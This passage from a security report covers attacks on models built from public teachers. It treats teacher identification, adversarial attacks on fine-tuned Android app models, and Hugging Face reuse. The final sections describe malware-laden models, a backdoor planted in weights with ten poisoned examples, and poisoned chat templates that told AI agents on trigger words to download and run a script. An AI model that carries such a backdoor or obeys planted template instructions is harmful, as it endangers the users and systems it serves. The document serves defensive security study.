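Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on 54 models that used none of the seven candidate teachers. It correctly rejected all seven for 44 of the models and named a wrong teacher for the other ten. Such an error would waste some of an attacker's time, but it might lead a developer looking for misuse of its teacher to accuse an innocent company.

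Training the copied layers generally makes identification of the teacher less accurate. The right teacher stood out much less when it used batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using averages that fine-tuning updates. Wang and colleagues' defence, which retrains the student to move it away from its teacher, cut correct identifications from 21 of 21 to 7 of 21.

Knowing the teacher helps an attacker extract a model. With at least 10,000 queries, copies built on the right teacher were more accurate and agreed with the victim more often than copies built on other teachers. The identification method could also help investigators find students of a teacher with a known backdoor. But when Chen and colleagues built latent backdoors into several teachers, they correctly identified the teacher of only 19 of 27 affected students and 15 of 27 clean ones.

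These experiments covered only image models. For published models of any kind, the weights can reveal the parent, the model from which another was derived. This is useful on Hugging Face, where the field that names a model's parent is optional, unverified and often empty. *modelDNA* (2026) cites at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 on traces of ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging or compression. Its own method reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with seven billion parameters. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to check reported family relationships between language models, but it needs gray-box access, which a customer of a private service may not have.

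### Students built from official tutorials

Wang and colleagues combined their fingerprint with representation matching to test the transfer-learning instructions of three machine-learning frameworks. For each framework, they identified the deep-layer student's teacher and then attacked the student. The last row shows a fully fine-tuned student.

| Framework | Teacher | Student's task | Layers trained | Budget P | Targeted success |
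|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 kinds of flower | Last only | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | VGG16 | 102 kinds of flower | Last only | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | Last only | 0.001 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | All | 0.001 | 87.4% |

Google's tutorial used the deep-layer method by default, and its sample code offered no other. PyTorch's allowed both methods but indicated that the deep-layer one was more accurate. Microsoft's recommended ResNet18 with full fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues got their 99.4% result with a different teacher and the deep-layer option. They say the tutorial's default produces a student similar to their fully fine-tuned flower student, on which the targeted attack almost always failed.

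The fully fine-tuned PyTorch student was nearly as vulnerable as the frozen one. Wang and colleagues think this is because such brief training changed the weights very little. With only two classes, a targeted attack is also no harder than a non-targeted one.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not attack customers' models, although Google's advertising named companies that had used its service. They trained even the Google student model on their own computer, following the same procedure, so the tests don't show how Google's servers would have handled the altered pictures.

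### Fine-tuned models inside Android apps

An app that runs a model on the phone gives a copy of that model to everyone who installs it. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, used such copies to test other developers' released models. They downloaded 63,112 apps from Google Play and found 394 with models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. Of these, 280 used only an unmodified Google framework for detecting faces, barcodes and text. The other 114 apps included 53 that contained a student model derived from a public teacher model.

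To identify teachers, they first listed each model's layers and counted how many changes would turn one list into another, as a spelling checker compares words. A similarity of at least 80% suggested a teacher. Then they compared the weights layer by layer. The longest run of identical layers shows how much of the teacher the developer froze. For instance, if a student matches a 156-layer teacher on 154 layers, the developer trained only the last part.

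TensorFlow Lite models are hard to convert back into a form that allows the gradient calculations an attack needs. Huang and Chen therefore trained a substitute from the same teacher, with the same layers frozen, to separate the class under attack from one other class. They got the best results when the other class was the one the app's model most often confused with the class under attack. They used the substitute to calculate pixel changes and gave the altered pictures to the app's model.

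They report success on 38 of the 53 apps, or 71.7%. This is a count of apps they managed to fool, and it doesn't mean that 71.7% of altered pictures worked. They give success rates for three apps, using 50 pictures of one class in each:

| App | Layers the developer trained | Success | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer recognition | All | 94% | Melanoma labelled as healthy skin |
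| Traffic sign recognition | Last only | 76% | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
| Banknote recognition | Last layer and 28 copied layers | 56% | 500-rupee note read as 2,000 rupees |

Full fine-tuning didn't protect the skin cancer app. In lab tests on flowers, the attack's success rate was 48% when all the student's copied layers were frozen and between 56% and 66% when 10 to 60 of them were retrained. Wang and colleagues' attack weakens as the student becomes less like its teacher, but Huang and Chen's attacker can inspect the student and imitate its fine-tuning. Results for private services therefore understate the danger to models that developers install on customers' phones.

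Most of the failures came from missing information. Some apps had no readable list of classes, and for rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, Huang and Chen couldn't find enough pictures to train a substitute. An attacker with access to medical images might succeed. But people who photograph their own skin have no reason to alter the picture, so an attacker would first need a way to replace it.

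### How concentrated reuse is

A tampered teacher does more damage if many owners build on it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analysed Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, about 0.15% of the 1.88 million available, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. BERT-base, a teacher in many of the text experiments, had 2.9% of downloads in a count limited to each model's first year on the site.

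These figures count downloads, and nobody knows how many of them led to a student model. The study counts at most one download per user per day, but some software still fetches old models automatically without using them.

Reuse is now spread more widely among developers. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Developers outside the top 20 have since grown from about 20% of downloads to more than half. Many popular publishers now compress, fine-tune or repackage models that others made. An owner who downloads such a copy has to trust the publisher as well as the original developer. The number of published models to check is also growing fast. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reports 2.56 million model records retrieved from Hugging Face in February 2026, and *modelDNA* puts the total at 2.9 million in July.

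### Malicious code and tampered weights

Criminals have repeatedly uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, but most news about "malicious models" concerns ordinary malware, which runs on the computer of the person who downloads it. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, which change the model's answers and can carry over to a student model. The table separates the two. Its last row is a researcher's demonstration, and the others are real incidents.

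| Case | Where the attacker put the harmful part | Effect | Would a student copy it with the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nullifAI" models | Code in the model | Opened a connection for the attacker's commands | No |
| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | A program beside the model | Stole passwords and other data | No |
| Two models, November 2026 | A program after the weights, and the chat template | Suggested a command that starts the program | No |
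| Three models, November 2026 | The chat template | Told AI agents to download and run a script | No |
| Paxton-Fear's demonstration | The weights | Wrote insecure code | Possibly |

heise online's *Hugging Face* describes the first case, which the security company ReversingLabs discovered. In the second, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number to win users' trust. Six other repositories contained a similar program.

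Victims of the fake OpenAI model had to run a script, but sometimes loading a model is enough to run an attacker's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for image generators, that let a model repository run code despite a setting meant to prevent it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026.

A scan of 3.27 million public repositories found the November cases, according to the Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The attackers used GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers. They added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software doesn't read. They also changed the chat template, the text that formats a conversation for the model, so that every answer began with a command that would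 extract and start the program if the user ran it.

The other three models were closer to a backdoor. A Hong Kong report, 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, says their templates gave hidden orders to AI agents only when the conversation contained certain trigger words. But the attacker did not need to train the models to add this behaviour, and a student model built from the weights with a new template would not inherit it. People had downloaded the five models 2,807 times before Hugging Face removed them.

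The scan's figure of five in 3.27 million isn't an estimate of how many models have tampered weights. The researcher behind the scan released a tool that checks files for hidden programs and suspicious instructions without running the model. If the scan worked the same way, it couldn't have found a backdoor in the weights. Counts of malicious repositories can also include pages with no working model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports at least 201 model repositories in one campaign, some of them empty.

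Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, planted a weight backdoor with ten poisoned training examples in about an hour, for less than $100. The model then reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Cost therefore doesn't explain the lack of reported weight backdoors. Criminals may find malware more useful, since a program on the hospital's computer could copy the X-rays directly instead of reconstructing them from a student model.

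### Why few reported cases is weak evidence

None of these incident reports describes a criminal using a backdoor in the weights, misclassification, membership inference, model extraction or model inversion against a student model. But the reports come from people who look for malware, and most of the five attacks leave nothing a malware scanner could detect.

These attacks can go unnoticed or unreported. If an altered X-ray causes a hospital's model to miss a case of tuberculosis, the hospital sees one wrong label, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Membership inference and extraction can use queries that resemble a customer's. An attacker who already has the student model's weights, or who intercepts its confidence scores, can attempt inversion on a private machine. According to Digital Trends, there are few reliable ways to detect a backdoor in a model's weights. A victim who discovers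 an attack may prefer not to publicise it.

Researchers have shown that some of these attacks work outside the laboratory. Huang and Chen fooled models from released apps, and other researchers recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's service. Researchers studying membership inference and inversion mostly attacked models they had trained themselves, partly because attacking a real hospital's student model could expose real patients.

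Criminal use can also follow a demonstration by more than a year. Pillar Security (2025) presented poisoned chat templates as a new technique in July 2025, after reporting it to Hugging Face and other companies. The company says the platforms did not class the technique as a direct vulnerability and left users to vet models themselves. The templates in the November 2026 scan appeared 16 months after Pillar Security presented the technique.
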